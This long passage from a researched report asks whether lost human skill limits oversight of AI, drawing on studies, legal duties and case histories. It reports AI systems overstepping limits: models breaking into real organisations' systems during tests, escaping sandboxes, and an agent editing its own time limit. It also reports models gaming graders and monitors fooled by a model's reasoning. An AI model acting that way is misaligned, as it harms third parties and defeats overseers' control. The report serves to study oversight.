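The two rates also give very different long-run predictions. At the rate for pilots, people who handed everything to a machine for ten years would keep 79% of their skill. At the rate for doctors, they would keep almost none. Park and colleagues warn that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover. The equations could give that result only if nearly all the skill had been lost, which would take far longer than a decade at the rate for pilots.

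For a larger test, Park and colleagues fitted the first equation to PISA mathematics scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, using the share of people with internet access as a stand-in for the share of tasks handed to machines. With only three adjustable numbers, the model accounted for 94.6% of the variation in scores. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because most of the variation is between countries such as Finland and Indonesia, whose scores were far apart throughout. A separate straight line for each country fits even more closely, though it needs 30 adjustable numbers.

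Having internet access is also very different from letting a machine do one's mathematics. Access spread almost everywhere in those years, so anything else that grew over the same period could also explain the decline. In Türkiye, one of the 15 countries, mathematics scores rose while internet use was spreading. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation doesn't establish a cause.

They estimated *K*, their measure of AI ability, by dividing each model's scores on four professional benchmarks by the scores of human experts. The table lists these estimates alongside the long-run skill their simulation predicts.

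| AI model | Released | Estimated *K* | Human skill predicted by the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | November 2022 | 0.57 | Above 80% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 0.86 | Between 16% and 59% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.94 | Between 5% and 16% |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.96 | Below 5% |

By this measure, AI passed the threshold in March 2023 and has moved well beyond it since, but nobody has observed anything like the predicted collapse. It could still come, because people take time to hand over their work and forget how to do it. Park and colleagues also warn that benchmark scores may overstate what AI can do at work. But without a predicted date for the collapse, the threshold is difficult to test and of little use to a government that wants to act before AI reaches it.

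The game of Go provides a test of the equations. Programs have beaten the best players since 2016, so *K* is at its maximum of 1. In the equations, people who face such a machine always gain by handing the task over, so they can't keep their skill by choice. Yet professional players improved, because the rules of official games don't let them hand over their moves. How much work people delegate depends on rules and institutions, which the equations leave out, as well as on how good the machine is.

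In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) are more careful about what such equations can show. Their model also has a tipping point, at which people's reasoning no longer adds enough to their stock of knowledge to sustain it. But they call irreversible decline "a modeling hypothesis and an open empirical question".

### Skills that societies really lost

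The best-known argument that a society could forget something important is about nuclear weapons. For *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers, who said that equations and computer programs weren't enough and that they also relied on judgement learned from older colleagues and from tests. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if design stopped and no new generation learned the work, nuclear weapons would in a sense be "uninvented". A country that wanted them again would have the documents but would have to rediscover much of what the documents leave out.

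History gives this some support. The Soviet Union took about four years after 1945 to build its first atomic bomb, although spies had given it a detailed description of the American one. But it also had to produce the plutonium, so missing know-how explains only part of the delay. MacKenzie and Spinardi did not claim the knowledge would be lost forever. People who knew that a bomb was possible, and roughly how it worked, would probably reinvent it faster than the first designers invented it.

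A few years later, the United States found that it had lost the ability to make Fogbank, a secret material used in its nuclear warheads. It had stopped making Fogbank in 1989, and around 2000 it decided to make more to refurbish old warheads. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, reported in 2009 that the agency in charge had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The agency spent $69 million solving the production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was at least a year late.

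The engineers eventually made Fogbank again, but following the old process wasn't enough. According to an account from Los Alamos, an American weapons laboratory, one of the original ingredients had contained an impurity that the material needed to work properly, and modern cleaning methods removed it. The original workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so the engineers found this out by experiment and could not have learned it from better records or longer interviews with retired staff.

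Fogbank is evidence that a society can recover a skill after nearly everyone who had it is gone. The engineers recovered it within years, but they had unusual advantages: a large budget, some records, a clear standard for the finished material and expertise in related work.

The skill of making complex gears may have been lost for much longer. More than 2,000 years ago, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze device whose gears showed the movements of the Sun and Moon. Historians know of no gearing as complex from the following thousand years. Some later devices may not have survived, since people often melted down old bronze. But if the skill did vanish, it was probably known only to a few workshops with few customers, and no successor had to learn it.

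AI differs from these cases because it can take over many skills at once. When Park and colleagues extended their model to two skills, people who handed one to AI could spend the time they saved on the other and become slightly more capable overall. That gain disappeared once AI was good at both. The Fogbank engineers had lost one process but still had their knowledge of chemistry and their testing methods. If a society let AI take over chemistry as well, it would have nobody to run the experiments, unless it could trust the same AI systems to run them.

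Recovery would also depend on how evenly AI spread. AccComp got help from consultants who had never stopped doing the work. A hospital whose doctors can no longer read scans can hire others who can, as long as some hospital still trains them.

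## Is lost human skill what limits oversight of advanced AI?

Lost skill doesn't seem to be the main limit on oversight of advanced AI so far. When AI systems broke into real companies' computers during tests in 2026, the causes, according to the published accounts, were faulty set-ups, missing supervision and the behaviour of the systems themselves. Tools can also check some of AI's work more thoroughly than any person could. But people still have to decide what an AI system should achieve, and a tool that checks its work against the wrong goal gives them false confidence.

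These findings bear on the argument's last two claims, that oversight depends on judgement formed by experience and that nothing else makes up for its loss.

### Who oversees AI

Several groups oversee advanced AI. Staff at AI companies test and monitor models, outside auditors examine the companies' safety claims, and regulators enforce the law. These people probably number only in the thousands, so employers can select and train them. There are far more ordinary users, and they get no such training, yet companies rely on them to approve what AI agents do.

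Skilled auditors can find faults in a leading AI company's reasoning. METR (2026), a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, but did not conclude that the risk was high. METR needed unpublished material from Anthropic for the review, and it has no legal power to stop the company from releasing a model. Lack of access or authority may therefore limit such an auditor well before lack of skill does.

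### The paradox of supervision

The engineers who build AI are among its heaviest users, so any loss of skill might show up in them first. In August 2025 Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. They reported using Claude, the company's AI model, in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year earlier. More than half said they could "fully delegate" no more than a fifth of their work, so most were still supervising Claude closely.

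Anthropic calls its main worry about skill the "paradox of supervision". Supervising Claude takes coding skills, and engineers may lose those skills by relying on Claude. One engineer cared less about coding without AI than about "my ability to safely use AI for the tasks that I care about". Another said that people tracking down a hard bug used to read a lot of unrelated code, which taught them how the whole system worked, and that they miss out on this when they no longer find the bug themselves.

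A security engineer said Claude had proposed a solution that was "really smart in the dangerous way", like the work of a talented beginner, and that only someone with experience would have seen the danger.

Other engineers weren't worried. One admitted to losing skills but said the skills could come back if needed. Another thought that talk of "getting rusty" wrongly assumes people will go back to coding without AI. That answers a worry about doing the work, but somebody still has to supervise it by judging AI-written code, even if nobody ever writes code by hand again.

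The survey shows what engineers fear, but nobody tested whether they had lost any skills. Their answers also weren't anonymous, and people with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply. Anthropic also analysed 200,000 records of its staff's work with Claude. Between February and August 2025, the longest run of actions Claude took without human input grew from about 10 to 21 on average. Engineers who step in less often may be getting careless, or they may have learned that Claude now needs less help.

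### What kind of skill helps

A later, much larger study suggests that knowledge of the subject matters more than the ability to code. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 sessions in which about 235,000 people used the company's coding agent between October 2025 and April 2026. An AI classifier rated each user's expertise at the task in hand. An accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which accounting rules the program had to follow.

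People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. In sessions that produced code, software professionals achieved success that the classifier could verify (for example, because tests passed) 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations.

Expertise at the task made a larger difference. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for groups rated intermediate or higher. When something went wrong, novices gave up without producing any code in 19% of sessions, compared with 5–7% for the other groups. Both comparisons are between similar kinds of work.

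Most of the benefit came from getting past the novice stage, and experts did only modestly better than intermediate users. If the same holds for catching errors, never-skilling would do more harm than deskilling, because an expert who got somewhat rusty would still be a useful overseer, but a trainee who never got past the novice stage would not become one.

But this study didn't count missed errors. A session could pass its tests and still produce a harmful program. The classifier also judged expertise partly by whether users corrected Claude, so people who caught mistakes were more likely to count as experts. And if AI takes over accounting as well as programming, whoever succeeds the accountant may lack the knowledge that made her a good overseer.

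### When AI outperforms the people who check it

Even a fully practised expert can't check everything that today's AI systems produce. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. The proof took 11 days to write and is 13 million lines long. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and mathematicians needed months to verify it.

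Checking work like this by hand is Bainbridge's "impossible task", however much people practice. This also weakens the worry about deskilling, because losing a skill matters less for oversight if that skill no longer helps people check a machine.

But AI systems also fail in ways that people can recognise. In *The Oversight Fallacy*, Passi and Singh, who study how people supervise AI agents, report that an automated scientist from the company Sakana AI sometimes exceeded the time limit for an experiment and responded by trying to edit the code that set the limit. An ordinary programmer who saw this would recognise it as wrong, so catching failures of this kind depends on whether anyone sees them in time.

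### Using AI to check AI

In scalable oversight, one AI system might criticise another's answer, or break a long task into pieces small enough for a person to check. In a debate, two systems argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Researchers hope that pointing out a lie is easier than defending one.

Akbir Khan and colleagues tested debate in 2024 with questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. The debaters could read and quote the stories, and a program confirmed that the quotes were real. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. The judges did well without reading the stories themselves, but the stories contained passages that settled the questions, and many real decisions have no such evidence.

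Such methods may become less effective as the gap in ability between overseer and AI grows. In 2025, Joshua Engels and colleagues had weaker language models oversee stronger ones in four games. They measured the gap in Elo points, the chess rating scale, on which a player with a 400-point advantage should score about 91%. At a 400-point gap, the overseer succeeded in about 52% of debates but only 10% of games in which it had to find a deliberate flaw in code. The games were artificial and the overseers were AIs, so the results don't show how a trained person with good tools would do.

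Companies already use AI to oversee AI at a scale no human staff could match. In 2026 Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for unauthorised access to outside systems. Automatic filters picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of an internet connection, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious.

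In the same investigation, Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it had studied in depth. New monitors that can block an action as it happens caught this behaviour reliably. Other monitors, which read a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the worst incident because the reasoning described the environment as only a simulation. An AI monitor gives little protection if it accepts another system's justification for its actions, and a person with good judgement may be the one who notices the problem.

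These tools make up for part of the loss described in the fourth claim, especially where people lack time. They also require new human judgements, because someone has to choose what the monitors should detect and how to respond to their warnings.

### Proofs that a computer can check

For some tasks, people can check an AI system's work without having to trust the system. Proof assistants such as Lean are programs that check every step of a mathematical proof and reject the proof if any step is invalid. The same method can prove facts about software. Kleppmann (2025) writes in *Prediction* that he would rather have AI prove its code correct than have people review it. It doesn't matter if the AI system makes things up, because the proof assistant will reject an invalid proof and the system can try again.

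Until recently, formal verification took too much expert time for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took a team about 20 person-years. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source code libraries and found bugs that had escaped detection for years.

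The proofs in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) would take a person 25 years to read at one line per second, eight hours a day, 250 days a year. They are the clearest case against the fourth claim, because a small, well-tested program checks them, entirely replacing human reviewers for this part of the work.

The proofs are quite narrow, however. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), they cover 239 test programs built from the libraries and show that these programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check if the input is smaller than 64 megabytes. They also assume a mathematical model of one type of chip, RISC-V, and of the Linux operating system. The proofs don't show that a program does what people want, so a file-compression library could satisfy them and still give users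 back the wrong file.

People therefore have to judge whether the system proved the right statement. Suppose a company wants a program that sorts customers' names, and asks for a proof that each name in the output comes after the previous one in the alphabet. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, so a proof checker would accept the proof. The company also has to require that the output contain exactly the same names as the input. Experience with faulty programs helps people think of such requirements, just as it helps them write tests.

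gasstationmanager (2026), in *Updates*, a post by a programmer who uses a pseudonym, warns newcomers against trusting an AI-written proof just because Lean accepts it. The post recommends keeping the statements in a separate folder and using other programs to compare the finished proofs with them. This prevents an AI system from proving a slightly different claim, but it can't tell people whether they wrote down the right claim.

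Machine-checked proof moves the need for human experience from checking the work to specifying the goal, and how hard that is depends on the goal. A school pupil can understand Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. The requirements for a hospital's records system might fill hundreds of pages, and experienced nurses would find omissions that a logician wouldn't. Nobody knows how to turn "give good advice about my marriage" into a requirement that a computer could check. For some goals, then, machine-checked proof does very little to reduce the need for human experience.

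### When people were right and nobody listened

Overseers can also judge correctly and still fail. In 1999, the British Post Office began installing Horizon in its branches. Horizon was an accounting system supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, and it used no AI. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, soon noticed shortfalls in their accounts that they couldn't explain. Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, watched a shortfall of about £2,000 double on the screen while she followed instructions from the Post Office's helpline.

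Many subpostmasters had the kind of direct experience that the argument says people need. They knew roughly how much money their branch handled, and they knew they hadn't stolen any. But their contracts required them to repay shortfalls, and prosecutors used Horizon's figures against them. British courts convicted more than 900 people between 1999 and 2015. Courts in England presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the records that could have provided that evidence.

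In 2019 the High Court ruled that bugs in Horizon could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions in 2024. It took about twenty years, but the subpostmasters' experience did help, because 555 of them, led by Alan Bates, were sure enough of their own honesty and bookkeeping to sue.

Their judgement did not prevail because they couldn't see how Horizon reached its figures, they had no authority to reject them, and the Post Office had strong reasons to defend a system it had paid for. More skill with accounts would not have changed any of this.

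### Rival causes of failed oversight

Passi and Singh expect similar problems with AI agents. They observed a laboratory where biologists and computer scientists test how well agents do research tasks, and concluded that to oversee a system well, people have to know what it can and can't do, see what it is doing, control it, and intervene in time. Companies tend to offer only a way to intervene, through a request for approval or a pause button, which doesn't help someone who can't tell when to press it.

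Lost skill mainly weakens the first of these conditions, but people may also lack knowledge because a product is new or its maker has explained it badly. Passi and Singh warn that users may become "moral crumple zones", people who take the blame for failures they had little chance of preventing. The term fits the subpostmasters well.

Another possible explanation for poor oversight is the speed and volume of what people must review. In *Mitigating Societal Cognitive Overload in the Age of AI*, Lahlou (2025) argues that AI produces more information and complexity than people and governments can handle, and that overloaded institutions then govern AI badly. Lahlou also expects overload to erode critical thinking, so overload and lost skill may reinforce each other. The paper includes no measurements, but its argument suggests a way to tell the two causes apart. Giving the same reviewers less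 to review will make them do much better right away if overload is the problem, but won't help much if they have lost the skill.

Volume clearly played a part in one case Anthropic has described. AI companies train models in environments, which are sets of tasks with automatic scoring. If a model can get a high score by cheating, it may learn to cheat elsewhere. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), by spring 2026 the company was making environments faster than its systems could vet them. It froze changes for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments it was using.

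Human reviewers also dismissed some valid warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in training for longer. This is the closest thing to a failure of human judgement in Anthropic's account. The reviewers may have been out of practice, rushed or following loose rules. Anthropic responded by tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning, which suggests it at least partly blamed the rules, but it published no data on the reviewers' skills.

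### The incidents of 2026

The clearest failures of oversight at AI companies that year happened during safety tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reported in July that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations during exercises in which they had to find a secret on a fictional company's computer. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the tests.

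One model, Claude Mythos 5, published a malicious software package on a public website, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. Another model attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. Nobody was monitoring the tests in real time. The two victims Anthropic had reached by the time of the report hadn't noticed the attacks either.

In August Anthropic discovered a fourth incident, which had taken place in January. Its first search had missed it.

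The people involved could have prevented this without rare skills, by checking the internet connection before starting, as Anthropic now asks its partners to do, or by watching the tests. Investigators could see that something was badly wrong once they read the records. Rebuilding the engineers' coding skills would have made little difference if nobody was watching the tests.

Their first interpretation was less reliable. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' aims, partly because Claude had written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic withdrew that judgement in September, after investigators reran Mythos 5 from points midway through the incident with clearer signs that its surroundings were real. The model usually kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models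 had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that it shouldn't have relied on what Claude said it believed.

This was an error of judgement by expert overseers, which Anthropic attributed to haste. They corrected it by running a new experiment, not by regaining an old skill. Overseers of advanced AI may need abilities that nobody had ten years ago, which people can't lose through dependence on technology.

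The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* attributes the problem to the evaluation supply chain, because the same outside partner had built all four tests. That explains why the connection was open, but not what the models did with it. It also doesn't explain two other incidents that year. OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw to break out of a closed test environment and reach the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the testers deliberately connected Mythos 5 to the internet, where it took unauthorised actions.

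The accounting firm AccComp, where staff forgot how to record depreciation, shows what a failure through lost skill looks like.

| Failure | Could the people involved recognise it? | Main reasons it continued |
|---|---|---|
| AccComp's missing records | No, until outsiders asked questions | Staff had lost or never gained the skill |
| Horizon's false shortfalls | Yes, many subpostmasters did | No authority, hidden records, an employer that defended its system |
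| Claude's attacks during tests | Yes, once they read the records | A wrong setting, no live monitoring, reckless models |
| Flawed training environments | Partly, but reviewers dismissed some valid warnings | Too much to review, loose rules and perhaps weak judgement |

Most of the evidence on the AI cases comes from Anthropic, which has an interest in how people explain them, though it agreed to give METR wide access for an independent investigation. Companies also tend to disclose dramatic events such as break-ins. A reviewer who slowly gets worse at noticing bad code would not make the news, so we can't rule out that kind of harm based on these incidents.

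### When careless approvals become training data

Poor oversight could also make later AI systems harder to oversee. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop that works as follows.

1. A tired or unpractised overseer approves an AI agent's plans without examining them, perhaps because they read well.
2. The developer records each approval as a success and uses it to train the next version.
3. Training rewards whatever wins quick approval, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim.
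4. The next overseer sees fewer signs of trouble and has less reason to think, so approvals become more careless still.

This happens whenever developers want well-checked work but measure approval, even if nobody intends it. Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and nobody has yet observed all of it in one place.

In 2024 Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained language models on human approval and then asked people with limited time to judge the answers. The training made the models better at persuading people but not at the tasks themselves. People accepted about 24 percentage points more of the incorrect answers on reading questions than before the training, and 18 points more on programming. This supports the third step, although the judges were short of time and information rather than deskilled.

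Something close to the second step happened at Anthropic, where reviewers' mistakes left flawed environments in training. To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own scoring. Models without this training did not behave as badly.

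People at Anthropic also noticed an early sign of a model tailoring its work to its graders. In February 2026, a version of Claude began to write notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant for honesty. To stop reinforcing this behavior, Anthropic went back to a version from three days earlier and changed the training environments.

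No study has found the last step, in which a model trained on careless approvals makes its overseers more careless. The feedback loop weakens when developers reward a model for code that passes tests, or have another AI system grade its work, because human approvals then matter less. That isn't necessarily safer, since tests and AI graders may also miss some kinds of errors.

### Losing power without losing skill

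People could also lose control while keeping all their skills. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they depend on people. A state needs taxpayers and soldiers, and a company needs workers and customers. In the United States, labour has received about 60% of national income for over a century. If AI systems do the work, institutions will have less reason to do what people want.

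Competition drives this process. A company that insists on close human oversight will move more slowly than one that doesn't, so careful companies may fail. The systems also influence each other. For example, firms that profit from automation can use their wealth to change the law. Kulveit and colleagues think that AI labour will probably be too fast, too large and too complex for people to oversee closely in any case.

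Skill plays a smaller part in their account. They expect people and firms to invest less in learning a task once AI seems likely to take it over. A student who expects AI to replace translators, for example, may never study languages. This would cause never-skilling without anybody using AI, and it would speed up the shift to machines. But under this theory, even a highly skilled population could lose its influence, because nobody would need its skills. The steps in the theory are plausible, but there is little measurement to support them, and past technologies often created new work for people.

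In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) of RAND, an American research organisation, propose a way to measure such a loss. In their model, a coalition is decisive if its members can settle a decision when they agree. A decisive coalition is minimal if it would lose that power by losing any one member.

In a committee of five people who vote by majority, any three members form a minimal decisive coalition, so there are ten such coalitions. If AI systems replace two of the members, there are still ten, but only one consists entirely of people. Replacing a third member matters far more than replacing the first two, because the AI systems can then decide everything by themselves.

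People can also lose power if the committee shrinks, or if an AI system chooses which options the committee sees. In the second case, five people may still cast all the votes but have little real choice. At the end of the process, a single minimal coalition decides everything. That coalition could be a dictator or an AI system, so it is important to track a coalition's members as well as its size.

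If researchers counted only the voters, a committee of five people who approve whatever an AI system recommends would look like healthy oversight, even if none of them thought about the decisions. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend testing whether an organisation could return decisions to people, which it could do only if it had kept enough human expertise. Lost skill therefore affects whether people can take power back more than it affects how they lose it.

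Another version of the argument holds that people's judgement and institutions were already declining before AI arrived, and that this decline makes people quicker to hand decisions to AI and slower to notice the results. School test scores fit this timing, because they began to fall long before chatbots. In the United States, the share of adults at the lowest literacy levels rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. The political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page examined 1,779 policy questions from 1981 to 2002 and found that ordinary citizens usually lost when they disagreed with economic elites.

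This evidence shows weaknesses that AI didn't cause, but it doesn't show that these weaknesses lead people to delegate more. Gilens and Page did not show that citizens once had more influence. In Anthropic's coding sessions, experts delegated more than novices. Claude took about 12 actions for each expert instruction, compared with 5 for each novice instruction. The experts may have delegated more because they could specify and check the work. Still, if people's judgement declined before they began relying on AI, restricting AI would not be enough to restore the judgement that oversight needs.

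## Can the skills that oversight needs be kept alive?

Organisations can probably preserve many of these skills. Airlines train pilots to fly without automation, and experiments have found several ways to make people think before they accept an AI system's advice. But practice takes time, users dislike some of the measures that work best, and European law requires few of them. Nobody seems to have shown that any measure keeps overseers of AI competent for years.

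### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act places duties on providers, which develop AI systems or put them on the market, and on deployers, the organisations that use them. Its main rule on oversight covers high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system safely.

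Article 14 also requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. Skitka's experiment suggests that awareness is only a partial remedy, because learning about the bias didn't clearly help students notice omissions.

Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. But Article 26 sets no test of competence and doesn't require anyone to practise. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, Hallsworth complains that the Act doesn't address whether overseers will have the skills, attention or motivation for the job, although Article 26 does cover skill.

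These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the regulation postponed them from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

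Article 4 of the Act, on AI literacy, has applied to AI systems of every risk level since February 2025. It originally required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that staff knew enough about AI. Since 27 July 2026 they have only had to take measures to support this knowledge, and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendments, describes this as a change from a duty of result to a duty of effort. Lawmakers argued that the stricter duty burdened companies, especially smaller ones. Even that duty would not have protected skill at the task itself, since a radiologist can know a lot about AI and still be out of practice at reading scans.

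Article 22 of an older law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that significantly affects them, with exceptions such as explicit consent. According to the World Economic Forum article, a token human review isn't enough. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the relevant data.

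In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it, even though the lender formally decides. The law firm White & Case's summary, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), reports that proposed changes to the GDPR were still being negotiated in summer 2026.

### When a rule makes a bad system look safe

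Ben Green, who studies technology policy, argues that rules requiring human oversight can do harm by making flawed systems seem acceptable. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies and concluded that most people can't do the oversight the policies expect of them.

Suppose a welfare agency buys a system that wrongly accuses some families of fraud. When critics object, the agency replies that a caseworker reviews every accusation. If the caseworker can't tell the false accusations from the true ones, her review doesn't protect the families, but it makes the system easier to defend and gives the agency someone to blame.

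Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a system before using it. The agency would have to explain why an algorithm suits the decision, provide evidence that people can oversee the algorithm as planned, and submit both to public review.

The World Economic Forum article suggests that the law should require overseers to show that they can override a system, not just to be present. This would answer much of Green's criticism if failing the test had consequences. If no caseworker could pass, the agency could no longer cite human review as a safeguard.

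The skills overseers would have to demonstrate depend on their job. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding levels of effective oversight. The first is taking over when the system fails, which an employer can test by switching the system off. The second is detecting the system's errors, which requires a test containing known errors. At the third level, the person and the system together do better than either does alone, so a test must also count how often the person overrules correct results.

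People pay more attention when they know someone is testing them, so a reviewer who passes a formal test may still approve everything unread a month later. Employers therefore also need measures that work on ordinary days. Mitchell and colleagues list about two dozen but give no figures for how well any of them works.

### Regular work without the tool

Aviation is the usual model for keeping skills alive, though its rules are less strict than people often suppose. In the United States, pilots must regularly fly without autopilot mainly in simulators, though the World Economic Forum article states the requirement without this limit. Since 2019, US airlines have had to train pilots to fly by hand at low speed, without reliable airspeed readings, and on instrument departures and arrivals. The Federal Aviation Administration has encouraged hand-flying on passenger flights in suitable conditions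 since 2013, but it sets no minimum amount.

Some evidence suggests that this kind of practice works. In a 2016 study, Andreas Haslbeck and Hans-Juergen Hoermann asked 126 airline pilots to fly an approach by hand using basic instruments. Short-haul pilots, who land far more often, did better than long-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did. The researchers couldn't randomly assign pilots to short or long flights, but the result suggests that long experience doesn't make up for a lack of recent practice.

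People also have to practise the right skill. The Boeing 747 pilots in the NASA simulator flew well by hand but lost track of where they were, so more hand-flying would not have fixed their main weakness. A lawyer who drafts a few standard clauses each month may stay fluent without practising the skill that matters most for oversight, noticing what a contract lacks. She would do better to draft a whole contract from a client's instructions and compare it with the AI's version.

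Professionals can practise their skills without putting clients or patients at risk. If an AI tool helps doctors find more tumours, turning it off for practice could harm the patients they see that day. Doctors could instead read old scans whose correct diagnosis is known, and they would also learn at once what they had missed.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly work unaided and alternate between doing the same task with and without aid. No trial seems to have tested whether either measure helps people catch more of an AI system's errors. Mathematical models predict large benefits from compulsory practice, but this result follows largely from the models' assumptions.

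### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

An employer can also make reviewers record their own view before they see the AI system's recommendation. In a 2021 experiment, Zana Buçinca and colleagues asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in meals by swapping ingredients, with advice from a simulated AI system. Some had to choose before seeing the advice, some had to wait for it, and some had to ask for it. People in these groups followed wrong advice less often than people who immediately saw the advice and an explanation.

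But people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The designs were also less helpful to people who don't enjoy hard thinking, so the reviewers who most need help may benefit least.

Deciding before seeing an AI's advice can make people more independent without making them better at telling good advice from bad. In 2022 Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-rays with an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's agreed with it less often, whether it was right or wrong. They took no longer, which suggests that this step can add little time when the person has to examine the image anyway.

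A programmer doesn't have time to write her own version of every large program before she reviews an agent's. She could instead write down what the program must do and where she expects it to go wrong, which takes a few minutes and gives her something to compare with the agent's plan. Nobody appears to have tested this shorter exercise.

### Tools that guide instead of answering

Deciding before seeing an AI's advice doesn't necessarily teach people anything. Krzysztof Gajos and Lena Mamykina compared several kinds of advice in three experiments on nutrition, published in 2022. People who chose first and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation made better decisions but didn't learn. Those who saw only an explanation, and had to work out the answer themselves, also made better decisions, and they did learn. The mathematics tutor in the Turkish school trial also left students to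 work out the answers, by giving hints instead of solutions.

These experiments involved beginners and simple questions. An overseer of AI agents faces a different difficulty, because the agents have already done the work and left a long record of it. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that exchanged 90 messages to answer one geography question, leaving a record of 7,230 words.

In the biology laboratory that Passi and Singh observed, the lead researcher used a simple graph to check an agent's analysis of how fruit flies walk. The graph showed the positions of a fly's left and right front legs. A walking fly moves them alternately, so if the two lines rose and fell together, something was wrong. He could read the graph in seconds, but only because he knew how flies walk. This check could still miss errors, because the graph looked plausible even if the agent shifted every label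 by one video frame.

Another case from the same laboratory shows why a tool that checks only the final answer isn't enough. An agent had to compare how fast flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then combined the averages, but it used one fly to represent the whole group. By chance the result fell within the accepted range, so an automatic check would have passed it. The researchers found the mistake only when they reviewed how the agent had reached its answer.

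Passi and Singh recommend that developers let users click on any part of an output to see the steps behind it. This would make such reviews quicker, but neither they nor Mitchell and colleagues report testing it. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an explanation may be wrong and still increase people's trust in the system.

### Planted errors

Airports test whether security screeners are paying attention by using software to insert pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real luggage. The screener learns afterwards that the weapon wasn't real. An employer could test people who review AI output in the same way, for example by removing a clause from an AI-drafted contract and seeing whether the reviewer notices. Someone would have to restore the clause before the contract went out.

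Planted errors may also make people more alert. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for objects in cluttered pictures. People missed the object 7% of the time when half the pictures contained it, and 30% of the time when only one in a hundred did. In later experiments, short bursts of pictures with many targets, together with feedback, helped people miss fewer rare targets afterwards. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so its reviewers may need planted errors more. However, these experiments tested searches for visible objects, and some errors, such as a missing clause, are not visible.

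An employer needs many planted errors to measure one person's performance. If a reviewer catches 7 out of 10, her true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. If she catches 70 out of 100, the range narrows to 60% to 79%. Planting that many could take months, so the method is better suited to assessing a whole team.

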